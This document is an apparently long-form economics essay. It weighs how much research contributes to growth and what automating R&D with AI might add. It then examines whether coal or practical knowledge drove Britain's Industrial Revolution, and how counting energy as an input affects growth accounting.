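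The remaining quarter of a point is a factual disagreement, and foreign research accounts for some of it. The official estimate covers research that American firms paid for, and Fieldhouse and Mertens study American budgets, but American firms also use ideas from Germany and Japan. Jones includes those countries' researchers because he doesn't believe that a country like Luxembourg grows only from what its own scientists invent.

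Some productivity growth comes from research that nobody records as research. Official counts focus on scientists and engineers doing work that normally requires a degree, so they probably missed the young Bill Gates and Steve Jobs. They also leave out the effort of starting a new kind of firm. But companies have made research more formal over time, so part of the measured increase in research may be a change of job titles.

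The rest comes from learning by doing, better management and the spread of known methods between firms. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of TFP growth to these, and argue that TFP varies too much between places and periods for research to explain most of it. This is a good argument about differences between countries and about any particular decade, but it is weaker over a century. Firms can only copy methods that somebody has already developed, so if research stopped, they would eventually run out of methods worth copying. Learning by doing does not depend on research in the same way, though much of it consists of learning to use newly invented equipment.

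### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested whether β is above zero by comparing research effort with progress in particular fields. If β were zero, more researchers would mean faster growth. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, while the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. Yields of the main American crops grew about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. The paper found the same pattern in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Research effort across the whole economy has increased about 20-fold since the 1930s, but TFP growth is no faster. According to the blog Nintil, a later study found the same pattern outside the United States.

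Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but also the mildest. The number of chip researchers grew nearly 7 percent a year, and dividing that by the 35 percent annual growth in chip density gives a β of about 0.2. The 18-fold increase in research produced an enormous amount of progress. Jones puts β at about 3 for the economy as a whole and at 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

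All of these tests infer ideas from their results. If breeders developed excellent seeds but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate, and the method of Bloom and colleagues would show a decline in research productivity. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate producing ideas from turning them into growth. They linked American firms to their patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labor productivity, and that link stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents did not explain.

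Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from an earlier version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen 50 percent since 1977, though the data were noisy enough that the rise could be due to chance. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents (those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones) per dollar. The article attributes the productivity slowdown to markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones and that lagging firms no longer catch up with industry leaders as they used to.

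Patents are an awkward measure of ideas, because a firm may file more of them to protect itself against lawsuits. The breakthrough measure partly addresses this. But the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, which could reflect either worse inventions or smaller rewards for good ones. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the literature has at least five measures of research productivity that do not move together.

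If Bloom and colleagues are right, machine researchers would face the same rising difficulty as human ones, and their numbers would need to grow quickly to offset it. If Fort and colleagues are right, machine researchers could keep producing inventions at a good rate, but firms' slow adoption would delay the gains. In either case, growth would not rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

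### From a small share to a small role?

Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, several times what they think research contributes now. But they claim that automating labor in general would add more. A larger economy could also reinvest its output and learn from experience, so productivity would rise without formal research.

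The historical share is weak evidence for this comparison because it depends on how much research a country did as well as on the return on that research. The 0.19 points that Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute to nondefense government research is small because very little was invested. At a return of around 170 percent, it implies that the stock of this research grew by only about 0.1 percent of GDP a year.

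Jones's 2002 paper is a clearer example of this problem. He could not estimate γ precisely, so he repeated his accounting with values of 0.05, 0.2 and one third. All three fit the same history, with ideas explaining 1.46 percentage points of growth each time. But they imply that a hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually multiply the stock of ideas by 1.3, 2.5 and 4.6 respectively.

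The effect on annual growth also depends on how fast research effort increases. At 4 percent a year, research effort takes about 117 years to grow a hundredfold. With γ at one third, that adds 1.3 percent a year to income once capital has caught up. If the same hundredfold increase happened within 30 years, it would add about 5 percent a year. The slow increase since the 1930s is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a fast one, and the results of simulations of automated research depend largely on how fast research effort could grow.

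Erdil and Barnett's own figures count against their rule of thumb that automating whatever the economy pays most for creates the most value. Total spending on something is a poor guide to the value of having somewhat more of it. By their figures, 1 percent more labor raises output by 0.6 percent and 1 percent more research raises it by about 0.12 percent, but the labor costs roughly twenty times as much. A dollar of extra research would therefore eventually add four times as much output as a dollar of extra labor. It would add ten times as much if 1 percent more research raised output by 0.3 percent, the elasticity they derive from Bloom and colleagues. These ratios are somewhat too high, since research also needs equipment and materials.

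The extrapolation can also overestimate growth. Past researchers had laboratories, instruments and test subjects roughly in proportion to their numbers, but a hundredfold increase in thinking alone would not bring a matching increase in these resources. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged abstract reasoning sufficient for only six, including just one of the five most important. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects automated intelligence to speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit output no matter how much the others expand. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

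Critics of Erdil and Barnett have mostly challenged other parts of the argument. One reply is that companies will automate AI research unusually early because its researchers are expensive, few regulations apply to it, and AI companies know the work and hold records of it. Research also tolerates failure, so a system that has one brilliant idea in ten attempts is useful in a laboratory, even though it would be dangerous in an operating theater. This reply could well be right about the order of events, but research could still remain the smaller source of value. Other critics say that research into chips or weapons matters more for national power than its share of GDP suggests, or that a cure for cancer would be worth far more than it added to output. Those are fair points, but they concern a different quantity from the one Erdil and Barnett measured.

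As evidence, they observed in 2025 that automating much of the programming in research had produced only marginal benefits. Critics replied that good coding tools were very new and few organizations had adapted to them. The observation also predates today's coding agents, so it now provides little support for their view.

The argument about revenue is stronger. Erdil and Barnett note that most of the benefit from research goes to someone other than the company that paid for it, and this is true of almost all of the high returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found. A firm deciding where to use an AI system will compare what it can earn from each use, so it may well choose bookkeeping over research, even where research would add more to the economy's output.

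## Did coal or knowledge drive the British Industrial Revolution?

Britain industrialized with very little formal research. Between the 1760s and the 1830s its manufacturers mechanized cotton spinning, switched from charcoal to coal for making iron, and began driving machines with steam. Most of the people who worked out how were craftsmen, mill owners and engineers. Some economic historians think the growth of this practical knowledge explains the Industrial Revolution. Others think the decisive change was coal, which gave Britain far more energy than its fields and forests could supply.

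### The case for coal

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that land limited energy use before coal. Nearly all energy came from plants, because people burned wood and charcoal, and they and their animals ate what the fields produced. Every use of energy therefore competed for land. Making 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland, so people used iron only where small amounts were enough. Coal removed that limit. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) cites Wrigley's estimate that English coal output in 1800 yielded as much energy as 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of England's area. By the 1820s, British coal supplied as much energy as a forest the size of the whole island. Wrigley considered coal necessary but not sufficient for the Industrial Revolution.

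Campop (2025), a group of population historians at Cambridge, doubts the older story that the English turned to coal because they were running out of trees. Woodland already covered only about 15 percent of England and Wales by the Domesday survey of 1086, and landowners later cleared woods because they could earn more by renting the land to farmers. This counts against a sudden timber shortage, but it fits Wrigley's main point quite well, since the land had become too valuable to grow fuel on.

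Robert Allen argued that British labor was expensive and British coal was cheap, so inventors had a reason to develop machines that used more coal and capital and less labor. The same machines would have lost money where coal cost more relative to wages, and they spread abroad only as engineers made them use less fuel. Kenneth Pomeranz attributed China's failure to industrialize first to the location of its coal. China had plenty of coal, but it lay in the north, far from the busiest regions on the southern coast.

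### The case for knowledge

Joel Mokyr, the best-known advocate of the knowledge explanation, points out that England had always had coal, but people's knowledge of how to use it changed. He argues that if coal had been scarce, inventors would have worked on saving or replacing it. He calls scarcity a "steering mechanism" for invention rather than its source.

Mokyr also compared countries. The Netherlands had peat and wind and could import coal by sea, yet Belgium industrialized and the Netherlands did not. In Ireland before the famine, coal cost 100 to 150 percent more than in Britain, but outside metalworking fuel made up at most 4 percent of costs. Mokyr estimated that Ireland's total disadvantage was no more than 10 percent of costs, which its lower wages should have more than offset. These comparisons suggest that coal was not sufficient for industrialization. They are weaker evidence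 that industry could have done without coal, because a small fuel bill may only mean that fuel was cheap. In 1875–84 the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton.

The knowledge Mokyr has in mind includes science, but also the skill of people who could file a gear accurately or keep a furnace at an even heat. It has little to do with schooling, in which Britain did not lead Europe. Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the chief source of this technical skill. Britain had more people who could build steam engines than France did, although France had the better theorists and a French textbook of 1790 covered the engines better than anything in English.

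*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) gives examples from cotton spinning. Richard Arkwright's spinning frame needed metal rollers, spindles and gears that meshed precisely, so he built it with the help of a local watchmaker. Insurers came to list a mill's machinery as "clockmaker's work" and its power supply as "millwright's work". At one mill in 1799, they valued the clockmaker's work at £950 and the millwright's work at £350. *The Wheels of Change* (Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek, 2021) uses the example of the millwrights who built water-powered machinery to argue that mechanical skill was a main reason why industry settled where it did.

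### What steam added to growth

One way to test the two explanations is to calculate how much steam power contributed to British growth, and when. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) does this with the accounting method that other economists had used for computers. The method counts more steam power per worker as capital deepening and cheaper steam power as total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

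From 1870 to 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year and income from engines was 2.2 percent of national income, so capital deepening added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points, to annual growth. The yearly cost of one horsepower, in constant prices, fell from £7.9 to £4.0. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, that saved about £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP, which adds another 0.05 points a year over the 40 years. Crafts made similar calculations for earlier periods and for railways.

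| Points added to yearly growth in labor productivity | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam had its largest effect about 80 years later. In 1800 Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam power and 120,000 of water power. Steam caught up with water only around 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. Crafts's national accounts imply that output per unit of labor grew a little under 0.4 percent a year from 1780 to 1831. On that estimate, steam supplied about a twentieth of the growth. In the four decades after 1830, it supplied about a quarter.

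Total factor productivity (TFP) also grew slowly at first. In the estimates Crafts used, TFP growth was zero in 1760–80, 0.3 percent a year in 1780–1831 and 0.75 percent in 1831–73. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews the newer research and again finds a gradual acceleration rather than a take-off. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2021) uses revised accounts that run to the present and places the nineteenth-century peak in productivity growth in the third quarter of the century, when steam also contributed most.

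Something other than steam must have produced the earlier gains. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) dates the start of sustained productivity growth in England to about 1600, more than a century before the first working steam engine. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) found that new technology, including technology built into new equipment, accounted for all of the acceleration in labor productivity, even though steam's share was small. Tepper and Borowiecki estimated the rate of population growth Britain could sustain, and attributed the large rise in that rate mainly to better technology and the shift out of farming, and only in small part to coal.

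However, coal did more than power steam engines. The Soft Machines blog article *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that only a tenth of England's coal went into steam engines by 1800. The rest heated homes, forges, kilns and brewing vats. Crafts's figures are strong evidence that steam power didn't start the Industrial Revolution, but they don't measure the contribution of cheap heat from coal.

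### England without its coal

Clark and Jacks (2004), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, studied coal in all its uses. They first asked whether better mining technology had made the growth in output possible. If miners were exhausting the cheap seams and each new one cost much more to work, the owner of a cheap seam would lease it only for a high rent, since the coal would sell for more later. Clark and Jacks simulated such a market and found that rents in the 1740s would have been about 42 percent of the price of coal at the mine. In more than 200 actual leases from northeastern England, rents averaged only about 10 percent.

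Landowners apparently didn't expect cheap coal to run out, and miners could have dug much more of it earlier if people had wanted it. Clark and Jacks estimate that productivity in mining rose just 0.1 percent a year between the 1760s and the 1860s. National output in the 1860s would have been 0.2 percent lower without that improvement, compared with at least 23 percent lower without the improvements in textiles.

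The real price of coal in London nearly halved between the 1740s and the 1860s because shipping costs and taxes fell. Allen's *Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* studies productivity in moving coal rather than in mining it. The low figure for mining therefore understates how much better Britain became at supplying coal.

Clark and Jacks then considered an England with no coal of its own. If it had imported all its coal by sea from Ireland or the Netherlands, and shipping had cost as much as it did from Newcastle to London, the extra expense would have been about 3.9 percent of GDP. They also considered a Europe with no coal at all, in which the English burned wood from the Baltic. Heating a home would have cost about twice as much, a loss of up to 2 percent of GDP by the 1860s. If industry had kept using as much energy, the loss would have grown by at least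 another 4 percent of GDP. According to Fernihough and O'Rourke, the published version of the study put the total loss at no more than 4 percent of GDP.

A loss of 4 or 6 percent of GDP is large for a single input but small next to the rise in incomes over the following century. The estimate for imported coal is fairly reliable, since merchants already carried between a fifth and a third of English coal by sea. The estimate for wood is much less reliable. Clark and Jacks calculate that an acre of managed woodland yields the energy of 0.87 tons of coal a year. Replacing the 22 million tons that households burned in the 1860s would have taken about 25 million acres of woodland, nearly as much as all of England's farmland. The forests of the Baltic and Canada could have supplied that much wood.

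But households used only about 35 percent of the coal. On the same figures, replacing all the coal with wood would have taken about 72 million acres, more than twice the area of England. Demand that large would have raised the price of wood and of the ships to carry it. Clark and Jacks expected that ironmaking and other industries that used a lot of fuel would have moved abroad instead, which would have slowed English growth only modestly, but they called this "no more than an interesting suggestion". If Europe had had no coal, ironmakers abroad would have needed wood too.

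### Coalfields and city growth

Fernihough and O'Rourke compared the population growth of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900 according to their distance from the nearest of 124 major coalfields. If coal-using technology mattered, cities near coal should have begun to grow faster than others once that technology existed, but not before. Because miners might have opened coalfields where a city was nearby, Fernihough and O'Rourke also used distance to rocks of the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal and were there long before any city. They allowed for each country's own growth in each period, and for rivers, coasts, soil and climate.

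Being near coal had little effect on the growth of European cities before the mid-eighteenth century but a large effect afterward. The effect came later outside the United Kingdom, which is consistent with the technology spreading from there. From these results, Fernihough and O'Rourke calculated that coal-using technology explained around 60 percent of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900.

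There is strong evidence that coal affected where cities grew, but the evidence for the 60 percent figure is not strong. Comparing cities shows how much faster those near coal grew than those farther away. If Essen grew by attracting workers who would otherwise have moved to Munich, the comparison counts that as an effect of coal, even though Europe's cities gained nobody overall. The 60 percent also depends on what Europe would look like without the coal effect, which the comparison cannot determine. The 2014 version measures access to coal as the logarithm of 10,000 divided by a city's distance from coal in kilometers. This measure is zero only at 10,000 kilometers, so removing the effect amounts to moving every city that far from coal. Dividing 1,000 by the distance instead would give exactly the same advantage for cities near coal, but would attribute a smaller share of total growth to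 it.

Research on particular industries also gives mixed results. Fernihough and O'Rourke cite studies in which access to coal influenced where Germans built cotton mills in the late nineteenth century but had little effect on where Americans built fuel-intensive factories after 1880.

### Mechanics and readers

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda ran a similar test for skill across the 41 counties of England to explain why textiles employed a large share of working men in some counties by 1831 and hardly any in others. To measure skill before the mills spread, they counted mechanics and toolmakers in their sixties in the 1851 census, most of whom had started apprenticeships around the late 1790s. A county with 1 percent more of these men had about 2 percent more of its workforce in textiles. A county where wages had been 1 percent higher in the 1760s had about 6 percent less. Skill, wages and access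 to markets together explained roughly 70 percent of the variation between counties.

New mills might also have attracted or trained mechanics, which would make skill a result of industry. Kelly and colleagues therefore predicted each county's skill from the fees watchmakers charged apprentices in 1750–80, which were low where many masters competed for apprentices. The results hardly changed, although 41 counties is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

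The wage result is a problem for Allen because the Industrial Revolution took place in the lower-wage north, while the well-paid textile districts of the south declined. But Allen compares countries, and Lancashire wages could be low for England and still high for Europe. Kelly and colleagues answer that English laborers were no more expensive than French ones relative to their output, and that highly skilled workers were cheaper in England.

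The 2023 version of their study reports that literacy, banks and proximity to coal had little explanatory power. This is weaker evidence against coal than it seems, because the test compares counties with equal skill, and coal was one of the reasons skill differed. Generations of smiths and founders had learned their trades where fuel was cheap. Birmingham and Sheffield grew up near coal, and Lancashire's watchmakers worked near a seam whose coal had so little sulfur that they could use it for brass. In the 2020 version, a county 1 percent closer to coal had 0.34 to 0.41 percent more mechanics. If proximity to coal increased skill and skill increased textile employment, halving a county's distance to coal would have raised its textile employment by about 60 to 75 percent through skill alone. Kelly and colleagues themselves call coal vital as a source of heat, and proximity to coal does predict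 where metalworking settled.

Coal may also have influenced industry before steam power. *Adam Smith revisited* lists coal and flowing water among the reasons the woollen industry moved to Yorkshire, partly because coal lowered the cost of living for poor workers.

The French evidence concerns a more educated group. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert's compendium of science and technology, to measure how many people in a city were interested in such knowledge. The data cover more than 7,000 subscriptions in 193 cities, according to their conference slides. In the first draft, cities with more subscribers per head grew faster after 1750 but not before, while literacy didn't predict growth. Squicciarini and Voigtländer also found, using an 1837 French survey of firms, that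 local knowledge raised productivity in the more innovative industries, which they identified from British patents.

Subscribers included many noblemen and officials, so cities with many subscribers may also have had other advantages, such as money and connections. Rosenberger addressed this in a later thesis by comparing cities whose booksellers had better or worse access to the publishers, which affected how many encyclopedias people could buy. The encyclopedias still appear to have raised city growth. But this evidence is about how France adopted new methods, many of which came from Britain, so it doesn't explain why Britain developed them first.

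These regional studies are more compatible than they look, because only Kelly and colleagues controlled for mechanical skill. Any advantage a coalfield city got from its mechanics therefore counts as an effect of skill in their study but as an effect of coal in Fernihough and O'Rourke's.

### The steam engine

The steam engine is the clearest case of coal and knowledge depending on each other. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 let steam into a cylinder and then cooled the steam with water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the air outside pushed the piston down. Each stroke also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to heat it again. Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate chamber, so the cylinder could stay hot. Later engines used steam at high pressure, which gets more work out of the same heat.

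The table uses Crafts's figures for coal consumption. The other columns are calculated from those figures for a 10-horsepower engine running 4,000 hours a year. The calculations use rough coal prices from the 1740s, about 5 shillings a ton at the mine and 23 shillings in London.

| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Coal's energy turned into work | Yearly fuel at the mine | Yearly fuel in London |
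|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen | 30 lb | 0.7% | £134 | £616 |
| Watt | 12.5 lb | 1.7% | £56 | £257 |
| High pressure, mid-19th century | 5 lb | 4.2% | £22 | £103 |
| Very high pressure, early 20th century | 2 lb | 10.6% | £9 | £41 |

If horses could do the same work for £300 a year, and we ignore the price of the engine, a Newcomen engine would save money at the mine but lose a great deal in London. It was therefore worth building only where coal was very cheap, and most Newcomen engines did pump water out of coal mines. Watt's engine would save money in both places, because his idea more than doubled the work a ton of coal could do. But the idea was worth having only because there was coal to burn and an earlier, wasteful engine had already found customers.

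Expensive coal encouraged invention too. Cornwall had tin mines to drain but no coal nearby, and engineers there adopted high-pressure engines in the early nineteenth century, decades before the textile mills. The mills needed a better boiler, which arrived in the early 1840s. Physicists did not explain why high pressure saved fuel until around 1850. So cheap coal helps explain why anyone built the first engines, but high fuel prices and better metalworking explain much of the later progress.

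The metalworkers owed a good deal to coal. Newcomen couldn't get his engine to work until craftsmen near Birmingham helped him. Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder was flimsy and fitted badly. He made progress only after moving in 1774 to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham, where the ironmaster John Wilkinson could supply accurate cylinders. Coal mining also trained some later engineers, including George Stephenson and William Hedley.

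One can divide the growth in steam power between coal and efficiency, but the result doesn't mean much. Britain had 5,000 steam horsepower in 1760 and 9.66 million in 1907, about 1,930 times as much. If engines ran the same hours in both years and burned coal at the first and last rates in the table, efficiency rose 15-fold and coal consumption about 130-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the multiplication into a sum, coal accounts for 64 percent of the increase and efficiency for 36 percent.

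But owners burned 130 times as much coal largely because the engines had improved. With Newcomen's engines, the steam power of 1907 would have needed 15 times as much fuel, and hardly anybody would have paid for it. Without coal, engineers would have had little reason to spend two centuries improving an engine. Like growth accounting's split between capital and TFP, the split between coal and efficiency describes what happened, but it does not show how much steam power Britain would have had with only more coal or only better engines.

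### Why a small contribution can still be necessary

Crafts measured what steam contributed to growth, whereas Wrigley claimed that sustained growth would not have happened without coal. Crafts says his method doesn't show how much faster Britain grew because of steam, since investors without engines would have put their money into something else.

Steam contributed little before 1830 because there wasn't much of it and water wheels were a good alternative. This small contribution is evidence that Britain could have managed without steam at that time, but it is poor evidence about 1870, when steam supplied 2.06 million of Britain's 2.3 million horsepower and water only 230,000. Replacing steam would have meant increasing water power tenfold, and millers and manufacturers had taken most of the suitable sites by the early nineteenth century.

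Coal also became harder to replace as a source of heat. Replacing England's coal with wood in 1800 would have required a third of the country's land, a heavy burden that imports could have lightened. By the 1860s it would have required more than twice the country's land. In a 2007 article quoted by Fernihough and O'Rourke, Clark and Jacks concluded that the textile revolution would have been well under way in the 1820s and 1830s before a lack of energy became a serious problem. That is probably right, but it also implies that energy could have become a serious problem later.

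When growth needs both coal and knowledge, the credit for it can't be divided neatly between them. Suppose a mine gains £100 a year from an engine and would gain nothing without coal to run it or a mechanic to maintain it. Losing either would cost the mine £100 a year, so the two losses add up to £200, twice the gain. Evidence that Britain needed either coal or mechanics therefore doesn't show that the other mattered less.

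The evidence on timing favors knowledge. English coal had been accessible for centuries, and the first great productivity gains came in cotton mills that ran mostly on water. Knowledge alone explains the decades after 1830 much less convincingly, when Britain built railways, multiplied its iron output and replaced water wheels with steam. Nobody has shown how an economy of that size could have run on wood, wind and water. Clark and Jacks's estimates stop in the 1860s, when Britain still had less than a quarter of the steam power it would use in 1907.

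## What happens to the residual when energy is counted as an input?

Standard growth accounting has no term for energy, and Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) observe that most growth economists give it no role. If extra energy raised output, much of its effect would end up in the residual, total factor productivity (TFP). Several researchers have tried to separate this effect from TFP by adding energy as a third input alongside capital and labour, and some report that the residual then almost disappears.

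Adding the amount of fuel as an input doesn't eliminate the residual. In *Accounting for Growth*, Ayres and Warr (2002) gave energy a weight of 0.04, close to its cost share, with 0.28 for capital and 0.68 for labor. This still left a large residual in American GDP growth from 1900 to 1998. No other weights would have removed it. With constant returns to scale, the growth that inputs explain is a weighted average of their growth rates, so it can't exceed the fastest of them, and GDP grew faster than capital, labor or energy.

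### From fuel to useful work

Ayres and Warr (2005), in *Accounting for growth*, a later version of the same study, replaced energy with useful work, the part of the energy input that becomes motion, heat or light where it is needed. They calculated it as

$$U = f \times B$$

where B is the energy available to do work in everything the economy takes from nature, including fuel, crops and animal feed, and f is the efficiency with which people convert it.

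Ayres and Warr estimated useful work separately for each use of energy. Horses and mules turned about 4 percent of their feed into work. For electricity, they could take the output directly from statistics. For vehicles and heating, they multiplied fuel use by efficiencies from the engineering literature. They left out human muscle because it was already negligible by 1900. Over the twentieth century, the fuel needed to generate a kilowatt-hour fell by a factor of ten, and American electricity use rose more than 1,300-fold.

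To link useful work to output, they used a production function from earlier work by Reiner Kümmel and colleagues, known as LINEX because it combines a linear term with an exponential one:

$$Y = A\,U \exp\left(a\frac{L}{U} - b\,\frac{L+U}{K}\right)$$

Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and U is useful work. Ayres and Warr chose a and b to fit the data. If A stays constant, there is no residual. The output elasticities, which serve as the weights in growth accounting, change over time. Capital's weight is b(L+U)/K, labor's is L(a/U − b/K), and useful work's is 1 minus the other two. Labor's weight therefore falls as capital and useful work per worker rise.

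With GDP set to 1 in 1900, the average squared error depended heavily on how they measured energy.

| Energy input | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| All raw energy, including crops and feed | 34.5 |
| Commercial energy only | 22.9 |
| Useful work, without animals | 3.6 |
| Useful work, including animals | 0.9 |

The last version reproduces American growth until the mid-1970s with almost no residual, apart from wars and other brief disruptions. After 1975 it leaves about 12 percent of growth unexplained. Ayres and Warr suggested that the gap might be explained by information technology or by the energy saving that followed the oil price rises of the 1970s. American cars went twice as far on a gallon in 1989 as in 1970, mainly because they were lighter and more streamlined. Such a car delivers more travel for the same useful work, so the model does not capture the gain. *Useful work and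 information as drivers of economic growth* (Warr and Ayres, 2012) later treated information as a driver of growth alongside useful work.

### Kümmel's weights

In *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium*, Kümmel and Lindenberger (2014) fitted the same kind of function to Germany, Japan and the United States. They used raw energy, but they let the function's parameters change over time. From those changes they calculated the effect of "creativity", their term for ideas, inventions and value decisions. The table gives their average elasticities next to typical cost shares.

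| Economy | Capital | Labor | Energy | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1960–2000 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.19 ± 0.20 |
| German industry, 1960–99 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.12 ± 0.13 |
| Japanese industries, 1965–92 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.14 ± 0.19 |
| United States, 1960–96 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.10 ± 0.17 |
| Typical cost share | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | – |

Kümmel and Lindenberger conclude that energy accounts for most of what economists call technological progress, and that creativity accounts for the rest. But creativity is itself a residual here, since it consists of whatever parameter changes are needed to fit the data. The margins of error for its contribution include zero in all four cases. Kümmel and Lindenberger also define creativity as something no learning machine could contribute, so their estimates can't be evidence about what machine cognition could replace.

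In the American figures, capital does more than energy to shrink the residual. Suppose capital grows 3 percent a year, energy 2 percent and labor 1 percent. Weighted by cost shares, these inputs explain 1.55 percentage points of growth. Weighted by Kümmel and Lindenberger's American elasticities, they explain 2.37 points. Capital contributes 0.78 points more than it does under cost shares, energy 0.60 points more, and labor 0.56 points less. Much of the residual disappears because the fit shifts weight from slow-growing labor to fast-growing capital.

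These weights also imply that firms employ far too many people, since hiring 1 percent more workers costs 0.7 percent of output but raises output by only about 0.14 percent. Kümmel and Lindenberger reply that firms can't freely replace workers with energy, because machines have a maximum capacity and only some work can be automated at any given time.

### Fitting series that all rise

Because output, capital and energy all rose through most of the twentieth century, many combinations of them fit the data closely. Ayres and Warr themselves cite the example of Hannon and Joyce, who in 1981 fitted three simple functions to American growth from 1929 to 1969.

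| Inputs | Variation explained | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and energy | 99.9% | Capital 0.03, energy 0.98 |
| Capital and electricity | 99.5% | Capital 0.99, electricity almost nothing |
| Capital and labor | 99.5% | Capital 0.23, labor 0.85 |

Depending on the production function, energy explains nearly all of the residual or almost none of it, and how well a function fits the data can't show which is right. Ayres and Warr concluded that statistics alone can't identify the best production function, and this applies to their own function too.

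The errors in Ayres and Warr's fit also persist from year to year. The Durbin–Watson statistic, a standard check, is near 2 if the errors in successive years are unrelated and near 0 if they persist. For 1900–75, Ayres and Warr report 0.24 and treat it as a pass, but it would usually be read as a clear failure, since it means that nearly 90 percent of one year's error carries over into the next. Errors that persistent are a common sign that series share a trend without one causing the other.

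Ayres and Warr reply that they later repeated the analysis with yearly changes, which removes the shared trend, and got essentially the same results. Kümmel and Lindenberger's statistics are much better, between 1.46 and 1.9, although adjustable parameters make such values easier to get. They also cite similar weights from cointegration tests, which check whether series stay close to each other over the long run. These replies make a pure coincidence less likely, but they don't establish the size of energy's weight, which ranges from 0.35 to 0.73 in Kümmel and Lindenberger's own results.

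### Which way the causation runs

People also use more energy because they are richer. Ayres and Warr's useful work includes home heating, cooking and private driving, which all rise with income whether or not they help anyone produce more. They accept that causation runs both ways. In their view, cheap energy lowers prices, which raises demand, and higher output raises wages, which gives firms a reason to replace more labor with fuel and machines.

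Economists have tried to settle the matter with Granger tests, which check whether past energy use and past output together predict output better than past output alone. A survey of 72 studies, which Semieniuk (2016) discusses in *Fossil energy in economic growth*, found conflicting results, often for the same country. Some studies found that energy use predicts output, some that output predicts energy use, some both, and some neither. Stern (2010), in *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth*, found a clearer pattern in studies that include capital and other inputs, where energy use does help predict GDP.

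That is some evidence against a purely passive role for energy, but energy use can predict output without causing it. If a manufacturer increases its coal deliveries a few months before opening a planned factory, the deliveries will predict the extra output even though the decision to expand caused both.

### Efficiency gains are ideas

The most serious problem with useful work is that it already contains technological progress. Its growth rate is the sum of two others:

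$$g_U = g_B + g_f$$

Only g_B is growth in the amount of energy, while g_f is growth in efficiency, which comes from better turbines, engines and furnaces and from the spread of electricity. When Ayres and Warr used raw energy, their average squared error was 34.5. Multiplying the same energy by f reduced the error to 0.9, so the whole improvement came from efficiency. For British steam power between 1760 and 1907, their method would count both the 130-fold growth in coal and the 15-fold gain in engine efficiency as growth in input.

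Ayres and Warr write that better energy conversion explains almost all of the residual, and acknowledge that achieving it took investment and labor. Their result is therefore best read as a claim about which ideas mattered. They argue that better ways of using fuel drove measured growth, while medicine and telecommunications contributed little to it before the 1970s, however much they improved people's lives.

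Even that claim is hard to test with a single national time series. Efficiency rose fairly steadily for most of the century, but crop yields and the precision of machine tools did too, so an index of either might also have improved the fit.

### Two centuries of Swedish data

Stern and Kander separate the amount of energy from the technology for using it. Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, start from Solow's growth model and combine capital and labor into one composite input, V:

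$$V = (A_L L)^{\beta} K^{1-\beta}$$

They then combine V with energy in a constant-elasticity (CES) function:

$$Y = \left[\gamma_V^{1/\sigma}\, V^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \gamma_E^{1/\sigma}\,(A_E E)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

A_L is technology that makes labor more productive, and A_E is technology that gets more output from energy. The constants γ_V and γ_E add up to 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the composite. Capital grows through saving and shrinks through wear:

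$$\Delta K = sY - \delta K$$

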